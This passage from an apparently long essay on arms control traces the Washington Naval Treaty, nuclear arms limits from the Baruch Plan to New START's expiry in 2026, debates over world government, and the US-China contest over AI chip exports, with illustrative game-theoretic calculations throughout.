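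Compliance was also easy to check, although the treaty did not provide for inspectors. Each government told the others when it authorised a replacement ship, laid the keel and completed the ship, and reported the ship's dimensions and tonnage. The replacement tables allowed three years between laying a keel and finishing a ship, and nobody could hide a hull more than 200 metres long in a shipyard for that time. A rival that noticed the keel within a few months could start its own ship and finish only a few months behind. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, such prompt detection makes cheating hardly worthwhile. The terms were simple enough to leave little room for argument over what counted as a breach. However, tonnage was harder to observe than the number of ships, and Italy and Japan later built some cruisers heavier than they declared.

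The treaty also made attack harder. Britain, the United States and Japan promised not to add to their bases and fortifications on many Pacific islands, including American-held Guam and the Philippines. Hawaii and Japan's main islands were exempt. Without a large base in the western Pacific, an American fleet would have had to fight far from its dockyards, so Japan could defend itself with fewer ships. Japanese planners believed that an attacker needed about 1.5 times the defender's strength, so they had wanted 70 per cent of the American total, which would have held the American advantage to about 1.4 to 1. The 5:3 ratio gave the United States an advantage of about 1.7 to 1, but the promise about bases helped make it acceptable to Japan.

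### How far states can cut their arms

Even with easy verification, the five powers could not have scrapped all their weapons. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) models two states that arm both to deter or win a war and to get their way in other disputes. They can agree to compete less over those other disputes, but only to the point at which neither would gain by going to war. Fearon calls this limit the "war constraint".

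Spending on deterrence also makes peace worth less to a state, because it cannot enjoy that money in peacetime. The more it spends on arms, the more attractive a war that might end the rivalry becomes. Its rival then has to spend more to deter it, which makes peace worth less to the rival too. In the usual account of the security dilemma, the trouble comes from uncertainty about what the other side wants, but states in Fearon's model can understand each other perfectly and still have to pay for arms.

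A much simpler version with invented figures shows how the constraint works. Suppose two equal states have incomes of 100 a year and each spends a on arms, so that peace is worth 100 − a a year to each. One of them can add b to its arms before the other responds, and then attack. Its chance of winning is its share of all the arms on both sides. Victory is worth 130 a year after the costs of the war, and defeat is worth nothing. If the one-off cost of the extra arms is small enough to ignore, peace holds when

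100 − a ≥ 130(a + b)/(2a + b).

| Spending on each side (a) | Value of peace | Value of war after a break-out of 5 | Value of war after a break-out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | 101.1 | 113.8 |
| 5 | 95 | 86.7 | 100.5 |
| 10 | 90 | 78.0 | 89.4 |
| 25 | 75 | 70.9 | 77.6 |
| 40 | 60 | 68.8 | 73.5 |

If a state can add 5 to its spending before the other responds, a treaty can cut spending to 2.5 on each side but no further. If this possible break-out is 12, the lowest safe level rises to 9. Peace also fails when both states spend too much. At 40 each, deterrence is so expensive that either state would rather go to war, even with only a slightly better than even chance of winning. If the possible break-out exceeds about 13, no level of spending keeps the peace.

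Battleships made restraint unusually easy on this account, because they took years to build and rivals could see them being built. A power that wanted to leave the treaty also had to give two years' notice, which gave the others time to prepare. But the lowest safe level of spending depends on the value of victory as well as on the weapon. If victory becomes worth 140 instead of 130, with a break-out of 5, that level rises from 2.5 to about 4.3. An agreement to spend 3 each would then collapse, even though the technology and the inspection arrangements had not changed.

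### Bargaining over the ratio

States that care about the future keep their bargains more readily but also haggle harder over the terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derived this from a model with two stages. Two states first hold out for whichever of two possible deals each prefers, and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma to enforce the one they chose. When both deals are enforceable and neither side gives way at once, the average delay is

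s / [r(1 + c₁ + c₂ − s)],

where s is the gap in value between the deals, r is the rate at which the states discount the future, and c₁ and c₂ are their yearly costs of having no agreement. With s at 1 and both costs at 5, a discount rate of 10 per cent gives an average delay of one year. If the states care more about the future and discount it at only 2 per cent, the delay rises to five years.

The formula fits the 1922 conference fairly well. High values of c shorten the delay, and failure would have been expensive because the United States had 13 capital ships under construction and Japan had an enormous programme of its own. Hughes also proposed a ratio based on the navies' existing strength, which gave everyone an obvious point to agree on. It probably helped too that the treaty was due to run only until the end of 1936, with a conference on technical changes after about eight years,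 so nobody was accepting a permanent ratio.

But this also meant the powers would have to bargain over the ratio again. When France ratified the treaty, it declared that the figures did not express the relative importance of each country's maritime interests and could not apply to other types of ship. Fearon finds that, between equally powerful states, unequal deals are harder to enforce than equal ones, because the side with less has more reason to break them. A weaker state may accept a poor share as long as a race would hurt it badly. Katō took this view in 1922, but his successors could disagree.

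### Cruisers, carriers and the end of the limits

The treaty defined a capital ship as a warship, other than a carrier, of more than 10,000 tons or with guns larger than 8 inches. The treaty placed no limit on the number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, according to the U.S. Navy's *Washington Naval Treaty*. All five powers soon began building cruisers at the upper limit of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, which became a standard design.

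Competition also moved to aircraft carriers, though within limits. The treaty let each power save money by converting up to two capital ships, which it would otherwise have scrapped, into large carriers. The United States converted the battlecruisers Lexington and Saratoga. Japan converted the Akagi and later the Kaga, both of which took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to limit cruisers. Britain wanted many small ones to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones that could cross the Pacific. The holiday on capital ships had probably made failure more tolerable, since it had paused the most expensive competition. In Fearon's formula, with a 10 per cent discount rate, cutting each side's yearly cost of disagreement from 5 to 0.5 raises the average delay before agreement from one year to ten.

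The five powers reached an agreement in London in 1930. According to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, they gave up their rights to start replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936, with some exceptions for France and Italy. Britain, the United States and Japan also accepted limits on their smaller warships. Japan got about 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 per cent in destroyers and equality in submarines. These ratios were closer to what its navy wanted, but many officers were furious that the government had overruled them on heavy cruisers. The Japanese army seized Manchuria in 1931, and opponents of the treaties gained control of the navy.

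In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It asked for naval equality with Britain and the United States, but they refused. The limits on total tonnage lapsed two years later. Britain, the United States and France signed a weaker treaty in 1936 that restricted the size of ships but not their number, and Japan did not join. In November 1937 Japan laid down the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

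The war constraint offers a plausible explanation. Japanese leaders had come to value expansion in China more and peace on Anglo-American terms less, so an agreement Japan had been willing to keep in 1922 no longer suited it. But the model cannot explain why their aims changed. That requires looking at Japanese politics and the Depression, and Wendt's claim that states learn what they want seems to fit this case better than any fixed set of payoffs.

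### How much the treaty achieved

The powers largely kept their promises on capital ships. Britain laid down two in 1922 and then none until January 1937. The United States and Japan started none between the signing of the treaty and its expiry. If each had cost as much as Queen Elizabeth did before the war, the 13 unfinished ships that the Americans gave up would have cost £52 million, about as much as the whole British navy had cost in 1913–14. This estimate overstates the saving in that the Americans had already spent money on these ships and kept two as carriers, but it leaves out the rise in prices since the war, the ships that Britain and Japan cancelled, and any that the three powers might have ordered later.

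The treaty did not account for all of the saving. Taxpayers were tired of paying for warships, and Congress might well have cut the American programme anyway. The powers also spent some of the money on cruisers. Still, it is hard to believe that all three would have built no battleships for more than a decade if each had been free to build and unsure what the others would do.

The treaty seems to have given its members nearly fifteen years of lower spending on capital ships and left them somewhat less ready for war afterwards. It did not settle their rivalry in the Pacific or prevent the war there, and it broke down once a major power was ready to fight, which critics can cite as evidence that it failed. The long pause in building also left Britain and the United States with ageing fleets and too few skilled shipbuilders when they had to rearm. But Japan's shipyards had been idle too, and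 an unlimited race in the 1920s might have brought on the crisis sooner.

How the treaty ended matters more to the argument from anarchy than the fact that it ended. The powers had given up something they valued with no ruler over them, and Japan left openly after giving the required notice. Secret cheating did not bring the limits down. The treaty is therefore better evidence against the argument than its supporters might expect, though battleships were an easy case. Fearon warns that governments tend to negotiate seriously only where they expect to be able to enforce the result, so the treaties they sign give too optimistic a picture of what they could agree on. The delegates at Washington also considered limiting military aircraft but decided this was impracticable because civil and military aviation were too closely connected. In December 1941, land-based Japanese aircraft sank HMS Prince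 of Wales, one of the first two battleships Britain had started after the limits expired.

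## Nuclear weapons from the Baruch Plan to the end of New START

The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs in August 1945. Less than a year later it offered to put the technology under international control, but the Soviet Union refused the terms. The two countries built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, then signed treaties to limit them and scrapped most of them. The last of those limits expired in February 2026. Nuclear weapons are much easier to hide than battleships, and far more people could die if restraint failed.

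### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 Dean Acheson, then second in command at the State Department, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity company, published a report on how to control atomic energy. They doubted that inspectors could police national programmes, because the same mines and reactors can supply either power stations or bombs. They wanted an international authority to own or manage everything dangerous, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and to spread the plants among many countries. If a state seized the plants on its own soil, the others would have perhaps a year's warning before it had a bomb, and they would have plants of their own.

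President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch added punishments for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with disarmament before international controls.

| | Baruch's order | Gromyko's order |
|---|---|---|
| First | All states accept the authority, its surveys and inspections, and punishment without a veto | All states ban the bomb, and any state that has bombs destroys them within three months |
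| Then | The United States stops making bombs, gives up those it has and hands over its knowledge | States work out inspection and enforcement, with the veto intact |
| Who suffers if the process stops halfway | The Soviet Union, which has opened its territory and has no bomb | The United States, which has disarmed while Soviet laboratories may still be at work |

The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. Truman told Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm. The Soviet Union would have had to let foreigners survey its territory when American planners had poor maps of Soviet industry. Jervis's advice to break a large bargain into small steps would have helped only a little, because a government can't take back a survey or a secret once another government has it.

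The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini in the Pacific in the weeks after Baruch's speech. In December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Security Council could not act without Soviet agreement, so the plan failed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Spies had helped, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the Soviet programme would have succeeded without them within another year or two.

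Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. If he wanted a bomb whatever the terms, the two sides were in Deadlock, with no shared interest that anarchy could have kept them from pursuing. That is roughly why Dafoe, who has studied the plan with Zaidi for its lessons about AI, does not consider it a clean test. But a leader who expected the Americans to keep their bombs whatever they signed would also have started a crash programme, so Stalin's haste does not show what he would have done under a plan he trusted.

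### The build-up and the treaties

The United States had about nine bombs when Baruch made his offer. The figures below cover military stockpiles and leave out retired weapons awaiting dismantlement. The earlier American figures come from declassified government records, and the Soviet ones are outside estimates.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
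| 1962 | about 25,500 | about 3,300 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | about 8,300 |
| 1986 | about 23,300 | about 40,000 |
| 2026 | about 3,700 | about 4,400 |

Counting retired weapons, the world total peaked at about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. No plan for retaliation needed that many. A large part of the explanation is "damage limitation", the aim of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can fire them, which turns every new enemy weapon into a new target. Suppose that each side wants r warheads for retaliation, plus k more for every warhead the other side has. Both are satisfied when each has

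r/(1 − k).

With r at 200, two governments that care only about retaliation (k = 0) could stop at 200 weapons each. They stop at 400 each if k is 0.5 and at 2,000 each if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, they never stop.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments into serious talks. Over the next half-century they negotiated most of the treaties below, some with other countries.

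| Treaty | Main restraint | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | No nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Five states may keep nuclear weapons for now, and all other members forgo them and accept inspection | In force |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Two sites each for defence against long-range missiles, later cut to one | The United States left in 2002 |
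| INF Treaty (1987) | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of cheating |
| START I (1991) | 6,000 warheads each, on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Expired in 2009 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996) | No nuclear explosions at all | Has never taken effect |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads each, on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Expired in 2026 |

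The need for inspections limited what the United States and the Soviet Union could agree on. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to check for underground nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. They banned only the tests that each could detect from outside the other's borders, and went on testing underground.

A state with a good missile shield could strike first and then block the few enemy missiles that survived. The ABM Treaty restricted these shields, and by leaving their cities exposed, both governments kept each other's threat of retaliation credible. The treaty seems to contradict Jervis's view that defence makes states safer, but the defences it restricted could also have helped an attacker. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed eliminating nuclear weapons altogether. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi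 and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*, the talks broke down over Reagan's plans for missile defence.

Fourteen months later the two leaders signed the INF Treaty, under which their countries destroyed 2,692 missiles and let inspectors watch. The two countries made some of their largest cuts without a treaty. In September 1991 the first President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev responded in kind within days. Each side matched the other's cooperation, as in Tit-for-Tat, with little verification. But the Cold War was also ending, so Wendt could fairly claim that the cuts came because the two countries had stopped being enemies.

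The Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably restrained more states than any of the other agreements. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Many countries that could build a bomb have not, although several rely on American protection and have felt American pressure. Members hold a conference to review the treaty about every five years. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, reports that the latest one deadlocked over Iran, as those of 2015 and 2022 had over other regional disputes. The treaty still binds its members after a failed conference, but those without nuclear weapons have waited more than fifty years for the disarmament that the nuclear powers promised to pursue in return.

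Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this partly to a taboo. Fear of retaliation can't fully explain why the United States didn't use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, since North Vietnam had none. The taboo may be weaker among the public than among officials. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino surveyed Americans for a 2017 article, and about 60 per cent said they would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians if it spared 20,000 American soldiers.

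### The end of New START

New START also gave each side a detailed view of the other's forces. Over its lifetime, the two governments exchanged more than 25,000 notices about the movement of their weapons and inspected each other's missile, bomber and submarine bases, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026).

This verification ended well before the limits did. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies were openly seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine, as the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) recounts. Russia also stopped exchanging data, though both governments said they still observed the numerical limits.

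In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to those limits for another year. President Trump called this a good idea but did not take it up, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The United States objected that the treaty covered only one rival. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, also complained that it left out Russia's shorter-range weapons. Russia answered that any wider treaty should include Britain and France.

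Reports conflict on what the two sides have done since then. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported within days that the US Navy had begun loading more missiles onto some submarines, which New START had prevented. This did not necessarily take the United States above the old limit of 700 missiles and bombers. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Россия соблюдает условия ДСНВ даже полгода спустя* (2026) that Russia was still keeping to the limits as long as the United States did too. The article also mentioned a six-month understanding reached in February. But Semafor had reported that Trump turned down even an informal extension, and a source in Russia's foreign ministry told Kommersant that the two governments were not discussing the subject.

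Published estimates also don't settle whether either side has exceeded the treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that Russia had 1,796 deployed warheads and the United States 1,770 in January 2026, a month before the treaty expired, according to the Ukrainian site LB.ua's *РФ і Китай нарощують ядерні арсенали* (2026). Both figures are above the limit mainly because New START counted each bomber as a single warhead, whereas SIPRI counts the weapons stored at bomber bases. SIPRI estimated that Russia had another 2,604 warheads in storage and the United States about 1,900. Some of these are short-range weapons, but each country could still deploy many more long-range warheads without building new ones. Satellite images can be used to count silos and submarines, but they don't show how many warheads a missile carries.

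The world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, about 83 per cent fewer than at the peak. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) warns that the decline will probably reverse, because states are dismantling old warheads more slowly and deploying new ones faster. China had about 620 warheads, up from 600 a year earlier, and *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (Kroenig and Marine, 2026) cites a projection of 1,500 by 2035.

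China refuses to negotiate limits while its arsenal is so much smaller. A freeze would hold it at about 17 per cent of the American stockpile. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan 60 per cent of the American tonnage in capital ships, and Japanese officers resented even that. When Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they agreed that nobody could win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable and did not mention arms reduction talks. A day later Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds to expect negotiations in the near future, according to the Spanish broadcaster RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo* (2026).

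Even without the treaty, the United States and Russia still carry out several risk-reduction measures from the Cold War, including advance notice of missile launches. *From declaration to feasibility*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, suggests extending that practice to China, which voluntarily gave the United States notice of missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. It also raises the possibility of a voluntary three-way ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China is unlikely to reach.

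American nuclear strategy may be changing in a way that matters more than the loss of New START's limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), the Pentagon plans to put more weight on short-range weapons and limited strikes, and may put less on damage limitation. This shift would lower k in the formula above and weaken the case for matching China's growth warhead for warhead. But a government that sees limited nuclear strikes as usable may be more willing to order one.

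### Why arms control is rare

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that states seldom agree to limit arms, even though nearly all of them would save money by doing so, mainly because of the transparency–security trade-off. A deal requires enough inspection to expose cheating in time, but not so much that it exposes any of the states to attack. For some weapons, no level of inspection meets both conditions, so even two governments that want a deal and are willing to punish cheating can't make one.

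Inspection can make a small nuclear force that relies on hiding more vulnerable. Suppose a country keeps its weapons at separate sites, and each has a 10 per cent chance of surviving a surprise attack. If inspectors then learned where the sites are and how the weapons move, that chance would fall to, say, 2 per cent.

| Number of weapons | Chance that an attack destroys all of them, before inspection | After inspection |
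|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 67% |
| 100 | less than 0.01% | 13% |
| 200 | close to zero | 2% |

The figures are invented, and they assume that each weapon's survival is independent of the others', which a breakthrough in tracking submarines would undermine. But they suggest why the United States and Russia, with thousands of warheads, could open their bases to each other while China refuses. *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, a Polish analysis from Portal Obronny, explains China's position in similar terms. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so its force has to survive an attack, and openness would give an enemy a list of targets. If this is China's real reason, a larger arsenal might eventually make inspection easier for China to accept, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to stop the build-up through inspection.

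Coe and Vaynman test their theory on Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War of 1991, on the great powers between the world wars, and on the Cold War. They estimate that these rivalries account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. In Iraq, UN inspectors searching for hidden weapons had to investigate the organisations that protected Saddam Hussein, and American intelligence used the inspectors' access. The United States and Britain bombed some of those organisations in December 1998. The Washington naval treaty fits the theory because foreign attachés could count warships without learning their vulnerabilities. In the Cold War, the two sides first limited long-range missiles in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count silos without entering the country.

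Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash* reports that Iran has refused to let inspectors into nuclear sites bombed in 2025, during the conflict with Israel and the United States. Even if Iran had no weapons program to hide, it would have reason to fear that the inspectors' findings might guide the next attack. If it did have one, it would also have reason to fear that inspectors would discover it.

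That ambiguity is also the theory's main weakness. Any government that simply wants more weapons can object that inspection would endanger it, and outsiders can seldom tell whether the objection is sincere. Soviet leaders called on-site inspection espionage for forty years, but Gorbachev accepted extensive inspections in 1987. Satellites can't explain that change, but Gorbachev's lower fear of attack might, and so might his wish for a different relationship with the West. The trade-off also doesn't explain why the United States declined Putin's offer in 2025, which included no inspections. It wanted a bargain that included China, which looks more like Fearon's problem of states holding out for better terms.

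### Whether nuclear weapons make anarchy unsafe

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks nuclear weapons have changed what anarchy means. In earlier centuries, violence was scarce and slow, and a state could protect its people by arming. Nuclear weapons have made violence so abundant and fast that arming no longer protects them. In the interview *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (2016), Deudney predicted either a catastrophic war or an exit from anarchy into some form of world government.

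But nuclear weapons also block the usual way of ending anarchy. In the past, states formed when one group conquered the rest, as the Tokugawa did in Japan, and it is now much easier to destroy a great power than to conquer it. A common enemy can also push people to unite, but humanity has none.

Deudney distinguishes world government from a world state. He wants governments to bind one another with increasingly strong restraints while they cut their arsenals and make the remaining weapons slower to launch. In one of his proposals, a global agency would hold part of the launch codes and release them only under agreed conditions. It could block a launch but not order one. SIPRI estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert, so there is plenty of room to slow launches. Deudney sees arms control as an early form of this order, and doubts only whether it can go far enough in time. He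 once expected that a nuclear attack would shock governments into reform, but now thinks it might set off more arms racing and more attacks.

Bostrom reaches a related conclusion by imagining inventions as balls that humanity draws from an urn. Most are harmless or useful, but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" holds that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes by small groups, no reliable mechanism solves global problems, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a halving of world output for more than a decade. He regards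 the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom treats nuclear weapons mainly as a narrow escape. A bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, so governments can monitor who is making one. He thinks cities would have been uninhabitable if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. In his "safe first strike" case, technology lets whichever state attacks first destroy the other's forces and escape reprisal. Each state then has a reason to attack, if only because the other might.

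Suppose peace is worth 100 to a state, being attacked is worth 0, and striking first is worth F. If the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, waiting is worth 100p, so it should wait only if p is at least F/100. When the state that is attacked can still retaliate, striking first is nearly as bad as being attacked. If F is 5, a government that is only 10 per cent sure its rival will hold back should still wait. If a first strike becomes safe enough to raise F to 80, a government that is 75 per cent sure should attack, even though it would prefer peace. Each government knows that the other can make the same calculation, which lowers p further. This is the most dangerous form of the trust dilemma, and it can end in war even if neither government is greedy or irrational.

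For four years only the United States had the bomb, which is close to a test of this case. In the late 1940s Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of nuclear weapons, but Truman did not do so. This counts only slightly against the idea that states will take any safe opportunity to strike, because a strike would not have been very safe. The Americans had few bombs, and the Soviet army might have overrun Western Europe in response.

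Kenneth Waltz, probably the best-known theorist of anarchy, argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that a few warheads able to survive an attack are enough to deter one, since no prize is worth losing several cities. In his view, a state with such a force does not need to match its rival's arsenal, so the security dilemma weakens and restraint can last without a higher authority to enforce it. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, made a similar point in August 2026 when he said that neither the United States nor China could "absolutely dominate" the other.

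China had no more than 200 warheads in 2006, when the United States and Russia had thousands. This seemed to prove Waltz right, but China has since at least tripled its arsenal. The superpowers' 70,000 warheads are also hard to reconcile with his view, unless their governments misunderstood deterrence for forty years, as he thought they had. His theory of what sensible governments should do offers little reassurance if real governments keep acting differently.

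The larger disagreement between Waltz and Bostrom concerns technology. Waltz's argument for stability depends on nuclear weapons surviving an attack, which submarines and hardened silos made possible but cannot guarantee permanently. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that more accurate missiles and better sensors were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy. A later invention might make a first strike safe for the attacker, and a world that relied on Waltz's argument would then have no other protection ready.

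### The danger of a world government

Waltz also objected that people who do not already trust one another would fight over who controlled a world government, so creating one might bring on the war it was meant to prevent. The economist Bryan Caplan worries that a world government, once established, could become totalitarian and endure. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes have been hard to sustain partly because their subjects and leaders could see richer, freer countries abroad. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign rivals to embarrass it or shelter its dissidents, and better surveillance could help it last. Caplan guessed that such a government had a 5 per cent chance of arising within a thousand years and then lasting for a thousand more.

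This is a serious objection to the policing that Bostrom describes, which for the most dangerous inventions would involve watching everyone in real time. It is weaker against Deudney's agency, which could only withhold launch codes. But that agency would also have to deal with any state that built a secret arsenal, the problem that led Baruch to demand punishment that could not be vetoed. Caplan's objection would apply to any body strong enough to disarm a great power.

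Suppose, for illustration, that a world government would prevent nuclear war for a century but had a 20 per cent chance of becoming a lasting tyranny, and that such a tyranny would be as bad as a nuclear war. Anarchy would then be the better choice only if the chance of nuclear war were below about 0.22 per cent a year.

### Eighty years without nuclear war

The record since 1945 cannot show which side of that line the world is on. If the yearly risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent throughout, the chance of avoiding one for eighty years would have been about 45 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, it would have been about 92 per cent. Because the lower risk makes that outcome only about twice as likely, the record is weak evidence for choosing between the two. It is much stronger evidence against very high risks. At 3.7 per cent a year, the chance would have been only 5 per cent, so the people who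 expected a nuclear war within a decade or two were probably too pessimistic.

These calculations assume a constant risk, though the risk was surely higher in October 1962 than in 1995. The worst wars would leave nobody to study them, but this problem matters less for a limited nuclear exchange, which would have left many people to study it.

In November 1979, a training tape made American warning computers show a large Soviet attack. In September 1983, a Soviet system indicated five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If there had been ten such near-misses, each with a 5 per cent chance of ending in war, the chance of avoiding war every time would have been about 60 per cent. Optimists reply that the safeguards worked each time and that the true chance per incident was far below 5 per cent. Historians can establish how many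 people would have had to make a mistake for war to start, but not how likely each mistake was.

The long peace refutes the claim that rivals with no ruler over them must soon use any powerful weapon they have. Deterrence, treaties, the taboo on nuclear use and luck all operated at once, so the peace doesn't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't suggest that agreements between great powers grow sturdier with practice. Washington and Moscow inspected each other's bases for three decades and learned to do it well. The pandemic interrupted the inspections in 2020. By 2023 Russia was at war with a country that the United States was arming, and Russia refused to let the inspectors back in.

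## The contest between the United States and China over AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep China from getting the chips that companies use to train the most capable AI models. China has responded by restricting exports of minerals that American industry needs and by making more chips of its own. The outcome is uncertain, but the contest has produced four years of evidence on what happens when one great power tries to deny another a general-purpose technology.

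### Why chips are a choke point

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised processors, and very few companies can supply them. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used ones. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan and prints the smallest circuits using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML, a Dutch company, can make. Two South Korean companies and an American one make nearly all the fast memory that the processors need. The US government can therefore slow a rival's AI development by pressuring a few firms at home or in friendly countries. It can't control algorithms in the same way, because people can publish, copy or steal them. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the AI company Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up.

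ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government won't license the export. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older machines and exposes each wafer several times, which is slower and leaves fewer working chips. Analysts cited in World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, think China will need at least ten years, and perhaps fifty, to match today's EUV machines.

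China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. A war there could cut off most of the world's advanced processors, on which American AI companies depend heavily. American rules already stop TSMC from making the best AI chips for Chinese customers, so China would lose less from a shutdown than it would have in 2021. It would still lose a great deal, because it buys many less-advanced chips from Taiwan, but the rules have weakened one of its reasons not to attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

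### Four years of moves and countermoves

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences, which it seldom granted, for sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia designed slower versions for China that stayed just under the limits, and a year later the department tightened the limits to cover them. China's first restrictions on gallium and germanium, metals used in electronics and infrared optics, took effect in August 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025). In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of high-speed memory and blacklisted many more Chinese companies. The next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

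Both governments were also subsidising factories. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside about $39 billion for manufacturing, and in 2024 China created its third national chip fund, worth about $47 billion. MForum.ru's *Huawei ожидает, что выручка от ИИ-чипов в 2026 году вырастет* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities pay up to half the electricity costs of data centres that use Chinese chips.

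In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced limits on AI chip sales to much of the world, with exemptions for close allies. The Trump administration never enforced them. Its tariffs started a wider trade conflict in April, and China responded with controls on seven rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. China announced much broader controls in October. Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping reached a truce in South Korea, and China suspended many of its measures for a year, as VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) recounts. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite. According to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), the mineral controls helped make Washington back down.

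The United States has also loosened its chip controls. In 2025 it let Nvidia sell China a weaker chip, which the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, described as the company's "fourth best". According to World Journal, senior Chinese officials found the remark insulting, and regulators privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia. In December 2025 Trump offered China the much more powerful H200, on condition that each chip passed through the United States for inspection and a 25 per cent charge. Some American officials hoped these sales would slow China's progress towards making its own chips, as Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* explains. By May 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году*, customs disputes and American demands to monitor the chips' use had blocked deliveries, and Chinese authorities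 were steering companies towards domestic chips.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced a rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that exporters need a licence to supply any data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies from China or 21 other countries more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They also need licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that buyers will divert the chips.

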